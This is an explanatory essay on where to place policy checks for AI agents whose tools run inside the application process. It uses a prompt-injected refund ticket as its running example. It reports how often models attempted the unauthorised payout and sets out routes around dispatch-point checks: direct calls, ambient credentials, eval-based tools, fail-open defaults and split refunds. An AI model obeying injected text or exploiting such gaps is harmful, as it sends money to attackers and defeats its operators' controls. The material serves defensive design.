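# Where a reference monitor can sit when an AI agent's tools run inside its own process

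## How a tool runs inside the agent process, and what a reference monitor must do

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task and a list of tools, then carries out the tool calls the model returns. The model only produces text, so ordinary software has to turn that text into a database query, an email or a payment. Agent frameworks such as LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI supply much of that software, as do the software development kits (SDKs) that model providers publish for building agents. With any of them, a developer can register a normal function as a tool.

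Such a function is an in-process tool. It runs in the same operating-system process as the rest of the application (the agent process) and shares that process's memory and credentials. This makes it quick to write but hard to control. A company that wants to control its agents' actions can install a tool gateway, a proxy that receives tool calls as protocol messages and allows or refuses each one. But a function call inside a process just jumps from one piece of code to another, so it sends no message for the gateway to check.

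Computer security has used the term "reference monitor" since 1972 for a mechanism that checks every access, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough to verify. Engineers and researchers disagree about where one could sit when tools run inside the agent's process. Their proposals range from a hook in the framework (developer code that the framework runs before or after a tool call) to a separate process that holds the credentials. The differences are easier to follow with an example of one tool and one attack.

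### A refund, step by step

Suppose a shop runs a customer-support agent written in Python. The agent reads tickets, and the application holds a secret key for the shop's payment service. One of the agent's tools is `issue_refund(order, account, amount)`. Shop policy allows refunds only to the account on the order, and only up to 200 euros. Someone then submits a ticket asking for 950 euros to be sent to a different account, in a paragraph worded as part of the complaints procedure.

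This is prompt injection, in which text the model reads steers it into actions its user did not ask for. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls "content, not code". That fits the ticket well, because the ticket's author can write anything in it but cannot alter the framework, the tools or the policy.

Models differ widely in how readily they comply. In a sweep of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, twelve cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the unauthorised call in about 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models did so in about 19%. Individual models ranged from never attempting it (gemini-3.1-pro-preview) to always attempting it (gpt-4o-mini). The wording of the injected text also matters. glm-4.7 attempted the call in 28% of trials when the text made a crude demand, and in all of them when the text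 presented the same action as a step in the user's own task. These attempts were made in a sandbox, on one author's set of single-turn scenarios, and the comparison between the two groups is reported without a confidence interval. The results are enough to show that some models in use will return the 950-euro call, but they are little help in estimating how often a given shop would encounter it.

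In LangChain, a developer registers a tool by writing `@tool` above the function. According to LangChain's documentation page *Tools*, the function's name then serves as the tool's name, its docstring as the description, and its type hints as the input schema, a machine-readable list of arguments and their types. The framework sends all this to the model along with the conversation. For the refund tool, the schema lists two strings and a number. If the function has an argument called `runtime`, the framework leaves it out of the schema, which hides it from the model, and fills it in at call time with data such as the logged-in user's ID or the message history.

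The model replies with a structured request that contains the tool name `issue_refund` and three values: the order number, the stranger's account, and 950. No money has moved yet, and the request is just data in the application's memory.

The proposed call then reaches the dispatch point, where the framework's code turns it into a function call. In LangGraph, the workflow library that LangChain builds on, a component named `ToolNode` handles dispatch. Mellafe Zuvic traced the code at fixed public versions and found that `ToolNode` looks up the tool's name in a dictionary of registered tools and invokes the match. The base class that all tools share then checks the shape of the input in the common cases and calls the function. An older LangChain path first wraps the model's request in an object called `AgentAction`, but looks up the name in much the same way.

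The shape check lets the bad refund through because 950 is a number and the account is a string. A developer could set a maximum of 200 for `amount` in the schema, and this request would fail. The rule about the account is harder to express, because the right value changes with every order and is stored in a database, so a fixed schema can't check the string against it.

When the function runs, it gets the payment key and sends a request over the network. The resulting refund is an effect, meaning a change outside the agent process. LangChain then converts the function's return value into a message, the model takes it as input, and the loop repeats.

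Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes capability gating, which determines which tools the model is offered, from per-call authorization, which determines whether a particular call with particular values may go ahead. LangChain provides capability gating by default and leaves per-call authorization to the developer. To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain's normal dispatch path a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the framework executed it against a mock backend. The call was a fixed one that stood in for a compromised model's output, so the demonstration tests only the dispatch code. Evidence that real models produce such calls has to come from the sweep. The audit calls the result a "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that an attacker's input induces to misuse its privileges.

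LlamaIndex differs only in details. Its multi-agent workflow also builds a dictionary of tools by name, checks that the requested name exists, and calls the function with the model's values. If the name is missing, the framework returns a "tool not found" result to the model and raises no security event, so a string of failed guesses looks like ordinary conversation. The workflow pauses for human approval only if the tool's author wrote a pause into the tool. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents with assigned roles, also lets developers turn Python functions into tools with a decorator, but Mellafe Zuvic's audit did not include it and so provides no evidence about its defaults.

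The audit included a toolkit from the payment company Stripe, which is closer to the refund example than any general framework. The toolkit has two coarse controls, a fixed list of permitted actions and whatever limits the developer has set on the Stripe key. Within those limits, the public code forwards the amount, customer and payment reference that the model supplied. If the key can make refunds, the client code therefore forwards the 950-euro refund as well as the legitimate one. Mellafe Zuvic makes no claim about extra checks on Stripe's servers.

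### A tool protocol without a server process

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) even for tools that are functions inside the application. Anthropic describes MCP as an open standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. It usually runs as its own process on the same machine, or elsewhere behind an HTTP address. The SDK also lets a server run inside the application.

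Writing one is much like writing a LangChain tool. The developer supplies a name, a description, an input schema and a handler, which is the function that does the work, and wraps one or more tools in a server object. According to Anthropic's documentation, this server runs inside the application, "not as a separate process". A tool can also carry annotations, such as a read-only flag. These are metadata and enforce nothing, according to the same documentation, so a handler marked read-only can still write to disk.

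The agent is split across two processes. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that the SDK packages the agent loop of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ships with a compiled copy of that program. When the application starts an agent, the SDK launches this program as a child process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the plain text channels that an operating system gives every process. According to Anthropic's hosting guide, the child process calls the model over the network and owns the shell, the working directory and the session files. The agent process, meaning the one where the tools run, is the parent, while the loop that asks for tool calls runs in the child.

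Anthropic's *Add in-process SDK MCP server support*, the change that brought the feature to an early version of the Python SDK, contains a function that handles JSON-RPC messages from the child process. JSON-RPC is a simple format for asking another program to run a named procedure. The two relevant kinds of request are `tools/list`, which requests a list of the application's tools, and `tools/call`, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. On receiving a `tools/call` request, the Python code finds the handler by name, runs it, and sends back the result. The same channel also carries hook callbacks and requests for permission to use a tool.

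The comments in that change list "no IPC overhead", meaning no overhead from communication between processes, as an advantage. This is slightly overstated, because the tool request still crosses from the child process to the application, just as it would cross to an external server on the same machine. The developer does run one fewer process, and the handler gains direct access to the application's variables, which the comments also list as an advantage.

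Developers often pass a secret such as a payment key to a program as an environment variable. In the Python SDK, the child process inherits the application's environment, so if the refund agent's payment key is stored this way, it ends up in two processes, one of which can run shell commands. Anthropic's guide advises against keeping tool credentials in the agent's environment at all.

### The tool gateway's view of a call

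If the refund tool ran on a remote MCP server, each call to it would cross a protocol boundary, where a tool call becomes a message to a separate program. A gateway at that boundary could inspect the message. It would receive a `tools/call` request with the name `issue_refund`, the order number, the account and the amount, 950. It could compare the amount with the 200-euro limit and refuse the request. It could also remove the refund tool from the `tools/list` reply so that some agents never see it. If only the remote server held the payment key, the agent process could not bypass a refusal, because it would have no other way to pay anyone.

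No such message exists for an in-process tool in LangChain or LlamaIndex, because the dictionary lookup and the function call both happen in the agent process's memory. The process still communicates with the model provider and the payment service. A proxy on the connection to the model provider could read the proposed call in the model's reply, but it could not detect whether the function ever ran. The payment service receives an encrypted web request in its own format, with no mention of a tool.

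The Claude Agent SDK is an exception because a `tools/call` message does travel between two processes, but a tool gateway still misses it. An operator normally inserts a gateway by changing an MCP server's address or launch command in the configuration, and an in-process server has neither. The early Python version of the SDK also removes such servers from the configuration it passes to the child process. A developer could access the channel between the processes because, as Anthropic's reference notes, the SDK's main function accepts a custom transport to the child process. The inspecting code would then run inside the application and would still catch only the calls that the agent loop requests.

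Mellafe Zuvic lists three places for a policy check (middleware in the application, a proxy on the same machine, a central gateway) and argues that the choice does not affect security as long as every call with side effects passes through the check. For in-process tools, nearly all of the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

### What Anderson and his successors asked for

The condition dates back to 1972, when a panel of computer-security specialists studied how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer, given that any of them might write a hostile program. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed that the system check each reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel called this idea a reference monitor. The list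 can be drawn as a table, with users and programs down the side, the things they might reach along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. For the refund agent, the cell would need a more specific permission than "write", with a condition on the order, the account and the amount.

Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements a reference monitor. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the check can switch it off. The system must always invoke it. And it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", with assurance that those tests are complete. The third requirement reflects the panel's low opinion of testing by attack. Every known team of hired intruders had broken into the systems of the day, and the panel pointed out that a team's failure would not have proved a system secure.

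Under the second requirement, if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and verifiable. This matters a great deal for agents. The panel's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor itself, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify, and several attempts to penetrate it had succeeded.

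A monitor in an agent framework may examine the tool calls that the framework dispatches while the rest of the application can still reach a payment service without going through the monitor. In that case, the rest of the application and every library it imports belong to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold.

Three years after the panel reported, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned the second requirement into a design principle called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant it to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. In the shop, it therefore covers the script that retries failed refunds after a crash. Complete mediation also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request,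 which is hard when all the code in the agent process presents the same payment key. Remembered decisions must be treated with suspicion too, because someone may have withdrawn the permission behind an approval given this morning.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a closer look but may still be acceptable. They also described protection as a wall around the thing to be protected, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. In the refund agent, `issue_refund` is the door to the payment key, and a developer can easily post a guard there. But there is no wall around the key, because all the code in the process shares the memory that holds it.

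### Four routes to the payment service

Without a wall, a request for 950 euros can reach the payment service in at least four ways.

1. The model returns a call to `issue_refund`, and the dispatch point runs it. This is the path traced above, and the one that most people have in mind when they talk about securing an agent's tools.

2. Other code in the program calls the function directly. A nightly job might refund cancelled orders, or a `close_complaint` tool might issue a refund as its last step. Registering a function does not seal it off, either. In the early Claude SDK code, the decorator returns an object that stores the handler as an ordinary attribute, which any code that holds the object can call.

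3. Some code takes the key and sends its own request to the payment service, through whatever HTTP library is at hand. `issue_refund` plays no part. The key is an example of ambient authority, power that any code in a process can use because the process holds it, without anyone having handed it over explicitly.

4. A tool that executes code runs a program, or a single line, that the model wrote. LangChain's documentation happens to contain a tiny example, a calculator tool that passes the model's text to Python's `eval` function. It is there to show how to set a tool's description, and nobody should take it for production advice. But `eval` accepts any Python expression, arithmetic or otherwise, and one that reads the payment key and sends a web request would run in the agent process like any other.

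An injected ticket can trigger the first of these whenever the model complies. The second needs code that acts on something the attacker influenced, such as a "refund due" field that the model filled in after reading the ticket. The third, on its own, mostly needs a bug or a malicious library, and an attacker who controls only content can't count on either.

In the fourth route, a tool executes text from the model, so control over content becomes control over code, which also opens the second and third routes. The Claude Agent SDK's built-in shell has a similar effect from the child process if the child inherited the key in its environment. A developer can withhold the shell from the model, and probably should for a support agent.

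Writing the policy into the body of `issue_refund` would fix part of this. The function would look up the order, ignore or reject any account other than the one on file, and refuse to refund more than 200 euros. This covers the first two routes, because both run that body. It doesn't cover the other two, where code sends the payment service a valid key and a well-formed request without calling the function.

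The panel behind Anderson's report drew a similar distinction. It thought the machines of 1972 could support a secure query system if the system checked every reference to its database and users could only submit queries. The panel added that everyone who designed or maintained the underlying software would have to be trustworthy, since any of them could plant a way around the check. It judged that no commercial system then available would be secure enough once users could write their own programs. A support agent with a few fixed tools resembles the query system. Adding the calculator moves it into the class of systems where users can write programs, even though the tool's description mentions only arithmetic.

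## The view that a check at the framework's dispatch point is enough

The simplest place for a check is the dispatch point. The argument for it is that the author of the fraudulent ticket controls only text, and anything that text induces the model to do must take the form of a proposed call, which the framework must then run. Against this attacker, only the dispatch point needs a check, and the full request is available there: `issue_refund`, the order number, the stranger's account, and the amount, 950. Because the check runs inside the application, it can also look up the order or the logged-in customer before allowing or refusing the call.

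Mellafe Zuvic adds that such a check works whatever caused the bad call. A model might propose the refund because a ticket contained injected instructions, or because someone tampered with its weights so that a trigger phrase makes it do so. Detecting that kind of tampering is an unsolved research problem, but the check doesn't have to detect it, because it compares the same account with the same policy in both cases.

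The check is meant to stop the confused deputy problem, a term from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. In the shop, the refund tool is the deputy. It has the authority to pay because it can use the payment key, but the ticket determines, through the model, whom it pays. A check prevents the ticket from controlling the payment by comparing the account with something the ticket's author can't influence.

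### Running the refund through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own version of the check, ScopeGate, is a short function that takes a tool name, the proposed values and some trusted context, and returns "allow" or "deny". No language model takes part in the decision. The operator writes the policy in advance. For the 950-euro refund, the function would work through these stages:

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate looks for `issue_refund` in the policy and would deny the call if the tool were missing. The shop has listed it, so the call moves on.

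2. **Authorization.** For each argument that the policy restricts, ScopeGate checks whether the value belongs to a set of permitted values. The stranger's account does not, and the call ends here with a denial.

3. **Money ceiling.** If the attacker had named a permitted account, the amount would come next. It must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling, so 950 fails against a limit of 200.

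4. **Idempotency.** An idempotency key is a label that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request. If the policy demands one and the trusted context has none, ScopeGate denies the call.

5. **Default deny.** Only a call that passes every stage goes ahead. Any error along the way also produces a denial.

The third stage is worded to avoid a bug in an early prototype, which checked whether the amount was greater than the ceiling. Programming languages have a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for which every such comparison is false, so a refund of NaN passed. The current version rejects NaN because it requires the amount to be in range.

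The second stage suits the shop's rule less well. In Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration, a merchant has one verified payout account, so a fixed set with one member is enough. The shop's correct account changes with every order. If the set contained every customer's account, an attacker could send the refund to an accomplice who also shops there. The shop could instead build a small set at the start of each conversation from the logged-in customer's orders. This would meet ScopeGate's main condition, that the policy must stay fixed for the whole conversation and no part of it may come from model output, even indirectly. The shop therefore could not build the set using an order number that the model had picked out of the ticket.

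The ceiling doesn't limit the total refunded either, because the published procedure keeps no running total. It allows five refunds of 190 euros, which also come to 950, if the account is permitted and each refund has an idempotency key.

A policy can also leave out the argument that matters most. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification in which each agent carries a signed credential listing its permitted actions and limits. The sample refund policy requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and compares each with the credential. With a limit of 200, it would refuse the 950 euros. But it has no rule about the recipient, so a 190-euro refund to the stranger's account would pass. Its amount rule also has the "greater than" form that failed in ScopeGate's prototype, so an earlier step has to reject values like NaN.

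### What the tests cover

Mellafe Zuvic ran 48 hostile calls against ScopeGate, which allowed none of them. The calls included account names with invisible or lookalike characters, values of the wrong type, altered tool names, odd amounts and missing idempotency keys. In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each denial. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorised calls. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that went through.

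A third test used a replica of a payment assistant, with an attack written as a routine update from the finance department. Two models, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini, each attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. It allowed all ten legitimate calls the two models made between them.

ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same input, so the zeros describe only the inputs tested and are not a failure rate. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to predict how often ScopeGate would refuse the shop's honest customers. A reader can learn more from the procedure itself, which is about twenty lines long. That brevity is a strength under Anderson's third requirement, that a monitor be small enough to analyse.

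The tests also don't show whether a framework will hand every call to ScopeGate. In the LangChain demonstration, the test code handed over the proposed call, and ScopeGate denied it. This shows that the procedure gives the right answer when it gets the call.

Uchibeke's evidence comes from human attackers who competed for a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, they got the model to take the forbidden action 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. Uchibeke designed the system and works for APort Technologies, a company in this business. The result also depends heavily on how much the restrictive policy forbade, since a policy that blocked every payment would have stopped every attack too. Still, the gap supports this view's central claim that a fixed check can block a forbidden action even after an attacker has persuaded the model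 to attempt it.

### Whether a hook can refuse a call

Such a check needs a hook that runs after the model requests a tool call and before the function runs. The framework must wait for the hook to return a decision and block the call if the decision is to deny it. Many hooks exist for logging, where neither requirement matters much.

LangChain is the disputed case. The Open Agent Passport attaches to LangChain's `on_tool_start` callback, and Uchibeke lists this integration as being in production. Uchibeke says the framework awaits the callback, so the tool doesn't start until the policy decision comes back. Mellafe Zuvic's audit concluded that a callback's return value can't block the tool call, and that these hooks exist for observation.

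Both accounts could be right. A framework can wait for a callback to finish and still ignore its return value, but the callback might stop the tool by raising an error if the framework lets the error through. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, which launched an open-source set of agent controls, also describes attaching them through LangChain's callback handlers, so more than one product depends on whether a callback can stop a tool. LangChain also has middleware that pauses a call for human approval, but the developer has to add it.

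CrewAI's `@before_tool_call` decorator marks a function as a check. Uchibeke describes it as another awaited callback and lists the integration as in production. Claude Code's hook, `PreToolUse`, runs synchronously, so the agent loop stops until it returns. The Claude Agent SDK sends hook callbacks and permission requests back to the application, so the developer's check runs in the same process as the in-process tools it guards.

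Some hooks cover only one kind of action. The Open Agent Passport attaches to the coding editor Cursor through `beforeShellExecution`, which, judging by its name, fires for shell commands, so a refund function would never trigger it. Other hooks can run too late to stop an action. Microsoft counts the input and output guardrails of OpenAI's Agents SDK among the extension points that frameworks already offer. A guardrail on the agent's final output would catch a rude reply to the customer, but it would run after the refund had gone out. To stop the refund, the shop needs a guardrail on the tool call itself.

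Microsoft's Agent Framework passes each action through middleware, a chain of developer code. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) shows how the Agent Governance Toolkit plugs into that chain, inside the application's process and without a proxy. In the paper's example, a loan agent has three registered tools, but a guard in the middleware permits only two. The model can try to call the third, `approve_small_loan`, and the guard is meant to block that call.

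The toolkit also has a setting called a soft block, which despite its name lets the action proceed. It raises an alert and lowers a trust score the toolkit keeps for the agent. Siddique's sample code for an agent that plans transfers of up to 1,000 uses this setting. With a soft block on the refund agent, the shop would get the alert after the 950 euros had left. The toolkit also offers a hard block, which denies the action.

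The effect of an error is harder to determine, because both the policy code and the framework handle errors. ScopeGate turns its own errors into denials. The Open Agent Passport denies a call when its authorization service is unavailable, unless the operator has set it to allow such calls for development or migration. But the policy code only returns these denials to the hook as values. If the hook crashes before passing the value on, the framework determines whether the tool runs.

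Uchibeke's formal argument depends on the same thing. Uchibeke concludes that no tool call can run without approval, but assumes that the framework invokes the hook correctly, so complete mediation is a premise of the argument. A shop can test this premise in its own version of the framework by replacing the payment service with a mock and sending the bad refund three times, first with a hook that denies it, then with one that raises an error, and then with one that never returns. If the mock records a payment in any run, the hook is not an adequate place for the check.

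### One policy for several frameworks

Because every framework has its own hooks, a company that uses three of them has to write the refund rule three times. Microsoft's answer is the Agent Control Specification, a module of the Agent Governance Toolkit. It defines a common format for the question "may this action go ahead?" and for the answer. (Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* warns of a name clash with the Agent Control Standard, a separate project begun at the security company Zenity. The two launched six days apart and share the initials ACS.)

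The specification defines eight interception points: at the agent's start-up, at the user's input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, at the final output, and at shutdown. Two of them fall between the model's request and the payment. After the model call, a policy can inspect the model's whole response before anything acts on it, and before the tool call, it can inspect one tool's name and values.

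For the refund, an adapter in the application would first assemble a snapshot, a structured record of whatever the policy might need. The specification's runtime takes the tool's values from the snapshot, adds facts the operator has declared about the tool, and passes everything to a rule written in a policy language such as Rego. The rule can allow the call, allow it with a warning, deny it, or escalate it to a person. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which documents the version built into the toolkit, adds a fifth verdict that replaces a value, for example to remove a secret from an email.

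This arrangement can express the rule that gave ScopeGate trouble. If the adapter looks up the order and puts the correct account in the snapshot, the policy only has to compare two strings. The application must do the lookup correctly and apply the verdict, because the runtime does neither. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the readme for the runtime, describes the application as the enforcement point and the runtime as only making the decision.

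Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* applies this check to an ordinary Python function, `send_email`. The application passes the function to a method named `run_tool`, which gets a policy verdict and runs the function only if the verdict permits it. Other code can still call `send_email` directly, without going through `run_tool`. The sample policy denies email to addresses at one outside domain and allows everything else. That is fine for teaching syntax, but a refund policy written the same way would block only the listed accounts and pay all others, including unknown ones.

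Speed is not much of an objection to any of this, because a customer waiting for a refund would not notice the delay. Microsoft reports that at least 99% of policy evaluations take under 0.1 milliseconds. According to *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, a page in the toolkit's documentation, that figure covers only the policy engine, which is the full overhead for a single agent in a single process. When agents exchange signed messages over a network, the page lists an overhead of 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds for the Open Agent Passport.

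### What happens when no rule applies

The same page describes a more serious problem, which is that the toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy. If a developer connects the toolkit to the framework but forgets the policy files, the dashboard will show the agent as "governed" even though no rule is in force. The toolkit denies an action when policy evaluation fails with an error, but it doesn't treat the absence of a policy as an error.

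Microsoft's draft specification *Agent OS Policy Engine* (May 2026) requires every implementation to allow actions when no policy document is loaded. If a document is loaded but none of its rules match, the engine uses the document's default action, which is also "allow" unless the author changes it.

This means a small mistake can let through a call that a rule was meant to block. Suppose the shop writes a rule that denies refunds when `amount` is greater than 200, and a developer later renames the argument to `value`. The draft requires a condition on a missing field to count as false without raising an error, so the rule stops matching, the default applies, and the 950 euros go out. Renaming the tool similarly defeats a rule that matches on its name. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists this case as "tool aliasing". If the amount arrives as the text "950" and the rule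 compares it with the number 200, the draft leaves the result to each implementation.

The draft also contradicts itself about outside policy engines, which companies use to keep their rules in one place. In one passage, the toolkit skips any engine that returns an error and uses the default action if all of them fail. In another, it must deny the action after any error in communicating with an engine. During an outage, a shop that kept its refund rule in an outside engine could find the rule not applied under the first passage, and would stop paying refunds under the second.

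Microsoft recommends a strict mode for production, in which the toolkit denies whatever the policy doesn't explicitly allow. This closes most of these gaps, because the toolkit then refuses calls to a renamed tool or under an empty policy. Strict mode doesn't help with a renamed argument if the shop allows `issue_refund` with one rule and denies large amounts with another, because the allow rule still matches. It would be safer to allow refunds only when the amount is present and at most 200, which is also the lesson of ScopeGate's NaN bug.

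Later releases have changed how errors are handled more clearly than how missing policies are handled. For version 4.0.0 of the .NET package, Microsoft describes outside policy engines as "fail-closed", and its sample Rego policy starts from `default allow = false`. The sample is a good one to copy, but it doesn't change what the engine does when it has no policy.

Version 5.0 of the toolkit adopts the Agent Control Specification as its policy layer, which Microsoft still labels a public preview. The layer returns "deny" when a runtime error occurs. In the tutorial's example, the configuration points to a tool name that doesn't exist in the snapshot, and the runtime blocks the call. Microsoft's overview does not specify a verdict for an interception point with no policy attached. A shop that upgrades should therefore keep an explicit default of "deny" and include a refund that ought to fail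 in its deployment tests.

### Limits that span several calls

The problem of the five 190-euro refunds remains unsolved. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit doesn't connect a series of individually permitted actions. In its example, an agent with permission to read a database and post messages copies the customer list into a public channel. The toolkit can cap the number of tool calls, but a cap of ten would still allow five refunds. The Agent Control Specification keeps no memory between decisions, so the application would have to include the earlier refunds in each snapshot.

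*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) builds that memory into the monitor. Agenra is a policy language with a decision core written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code. Besides limits on values, its policies can contain quotas and refer to facts that the agent discovers during the task.

A refund policy in Agenra might start with an empty slot named `target`. Only one designated lookup, with arguments fixed before the task begins, can fill it, in this case with the account on the order. The policy would then permit one refund of at most 200 euros to the account in `target`. The stranger's account won't match, however many times the model proposes it. A supposedly corrected account in a ticket can't fill the slot, because it would come from the wrong tool.

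When the model proposes a valid refund of 190 euros, the Lean core deducts the one permitted use before Python runs the function, so a second refund fails. The deduction stands even if the payment service times out, because the money may have moved before the connection broke. This is the safe choice, but a legitimate retry needs new permission from the application.

Quotas also make policies harder to edit, because widening one permission can block a legitimate action and allow a duplicate. Suppose a task permits one refund on order B and one on order A, and the monitor tries the permissions in that sequence. The agent can refund A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either order, the refund on A uses it up. The monitor then blocks the refund on B but would allow a second refund on A.

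Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues provide a check for such edits. On 51 policy revisions that they wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising the quota from one refund to two preserves every existing workflow but also permits a second payment.

Agenra's proofs cover the core that makes the decisions at run time, which goes further towards Anderson's demand for verification than tests can. They do not cover the Python code that translates the policy, carries each request to Lean and invokes the tool, which remains in the trusted computing base. If a faulty adapter gave Lean the customer's account but gave the payment function the stranger's, the money would go to the wrong person even though every proof still held. The design also relies on the identity of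 Python objects to keep the agent within its permitted interface, and the paper acknowledges that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code running in the process.

Agenra also assumes that each tool performs only the effects the application has declared for it. If the shop's `close_complaint` tool issues a refund as its last step, its declaration must include the refund. The monitor checks the declaration when the model proposes the call and cannot inspect what the function does once it starts.

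## The view that checks should be woven into the program's own calls

A check at the dispatch point covers the call to `issue_refund` but nothing the function does afterwards. The function moves the money a few lines later, when it sends a web request to the payment service. Some researchers would therefore add checks there too, using a tool that alters the program so that a check runs before each sensitive operation, whichever code performs it. The result is called an inlined reference monitor because its checks sit inside the program being monitored.

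### Rewriting a program so that it checks itself

Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, began with the drawbacks of keeping the monitor in a separate area of memory. Each check requires a switch from the program to the monitor and back, which takes time. The separation also limits what a policy can refer to. An operating system takes control when a program calls it to open a file, so a policy can refer to files, but not to refunds, which the operating system doesn't represent.

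Their tool, SASI, inserted code before each instruction in a compiled program, except where it could determine in advance that the policy being enforced had no bearing on the instruction. One of their sample policies forbids a program to send network messages after it has read a file. Just before a file read, the inserted code sets a variable to record that sending is forbidden. Just before a send, it checks that variable and halts the program if it is set.

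A program that contains its own monitor might disable it. Erlingsson and Schneider therefore had to stop the program from changing the monitor's variables, jumping past the checks, altering its own code, or loading code that the rewriter had not processed. In the Java version of SASI, the language provided most of this protection. Java's type safety prevents a program from jumping to an arbitrary instruction, and SASI gave its variables names and types that the program could not reach. Policies also had to forbid loading new classes at run time and using reflection, which lets a program inspect and manipulate itself. On Intel processors, SASI relied on regularities in the output of one C compiler and added memory checks to protect the other checks. One memory-heavy benchmark then took 3.6 times as long to run as the original program.

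The Java version was not measurably slower than Java's built-in security checks. Its trusted code came to about 4,200 lines, excluding the tools that disassemble and reassemble Java code, so it arguably met Anderson's demand for a monitor small enough to verify. A year later, *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 2000) presented two inlined monitors that enforced one of Java's own access rules, and one of the monitors ran at a competitive speed.

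Still, they didn't consider either SASI prototype practical. Intel machine code doesn't explicitly represent functions, so a policy's author had to recognise function calls from patterns of instructions. Compiled Java keeps the names of classes and methods, and they chose to continue with Java. But a monitor that checks only method calls can't enforce a rule about a variable that the program accesses directly. In the shop's case, it could stop code from sending the payment key somewhere but not from reading it.

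Finding all the relevant calls is also harder than it sounds. In *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, Vanoverberghe and Piessens call complete mediation "non-trivial" in an object-oriented language. One difficulty in such languages is that the same line of code can run different methods depending on which object it receives.

### FORGE's two layers of wrappers

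*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents with a system called FORGE. FORGE works on Python functions rather than machine instructions, replacing selected functions with wrappers that consult a monitor first.

The method comes from aspect-oriented programming, a technique from the late 1990s for rules that apply in many scattered places. The programmer writes the extra code once and describes where it belongs, and a tool inserts it there, a step called weaving. *Securing AI agents*, a post by SASY Labs, which publishes FORGE's code, gives the example of a rule that refunds over $100 need a manager's approval. If developers copied that check by hand everywhere it was needed, someone who later added another such place could leave it out.

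FORGE wraps the dispatch functions of the agent frameworks LangChain, Google's Agent Development Kit and Langroid. It also wraps the methods that send requests in `httpx` and `requests`, two Python libraries for web traffic. If `issue_refund` pays through `requests`, two checks apply to the 950-euro refund. The first covers the tool's name, the order, the account and the amount before the function runs. The second covers the web request itself, just before the function contacts the payment service. This second check would also apply to a `close_complaint` tool that issues a refund as its last step, even if its developer had never declared the refund. Such undeclared actions were the weak point in Agenra.

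Only the interception happens inside the agent process. The wrappers send each action to a policy engine that runs separately, and wait for its decision. The engine verifies the caller's credentials itself, so code in the agent can't obtain a manager's permissions just by identifying itself as the manager.

### From the ticket to a verdict

FORGE decides on a refund using the refund's provenance, the record of which inputs, messages and tool results may have influenced it. FORGE stores this record as an event graph, in which each message, tool call and tool result has an arrow to any later event that may depend on it.

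Nobody can tell for certain which sentence in a model's input produced a given output, so FORGE draws an arrow to each model reply from every message in the history that the model received. Extra arrows can cause needless refusals, but this is safer than missing an arrow, which can let a bad call through.

For the fraudulent ticket, arrows lead from the ticket to the model's request to look up the order, on to the result of that lookup, and then to the model's proposal to refund 950 euros. FORGE handles the proposal as follows:

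1. The wrapper finds the message that led to the action. Some frameworks create an object for each tool call, and FORGE tags that object with the message's identifier. A web request sent from inside a tool has no such object, so FORGE keeps the identifier in a variable that accompanies the running code.

2. The policy engine waits until its copy of the graph contains everything that this message depends on. Otherwise a quick refund could get its verdict before the ticket had reached the engine.

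3. The monitor collects the facts about the action, the authenticated identity behind it, and the relevant part of the graph.

4. The engine applies the policy to these facts. If any rule produces "deny", FORGE blocks the action and returns the reason to the agent. If no rule produces "deny" and at least one produces "allow", the action goes ahead.

5. If no rule produces either, the deployment's default applies. A shop has to set this to "deny", for the same reasons as in Microsoft's toolkit.

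### A rule for refunds influenced by untrusted text

FORGE's policies are written rules in Datalog, a logic language that originated in database research. Each rule says that one fact follows from others. A first attempt at a refund rule might be:

```
Deny(a) :- IsRefund(a), Tainted(a).
```

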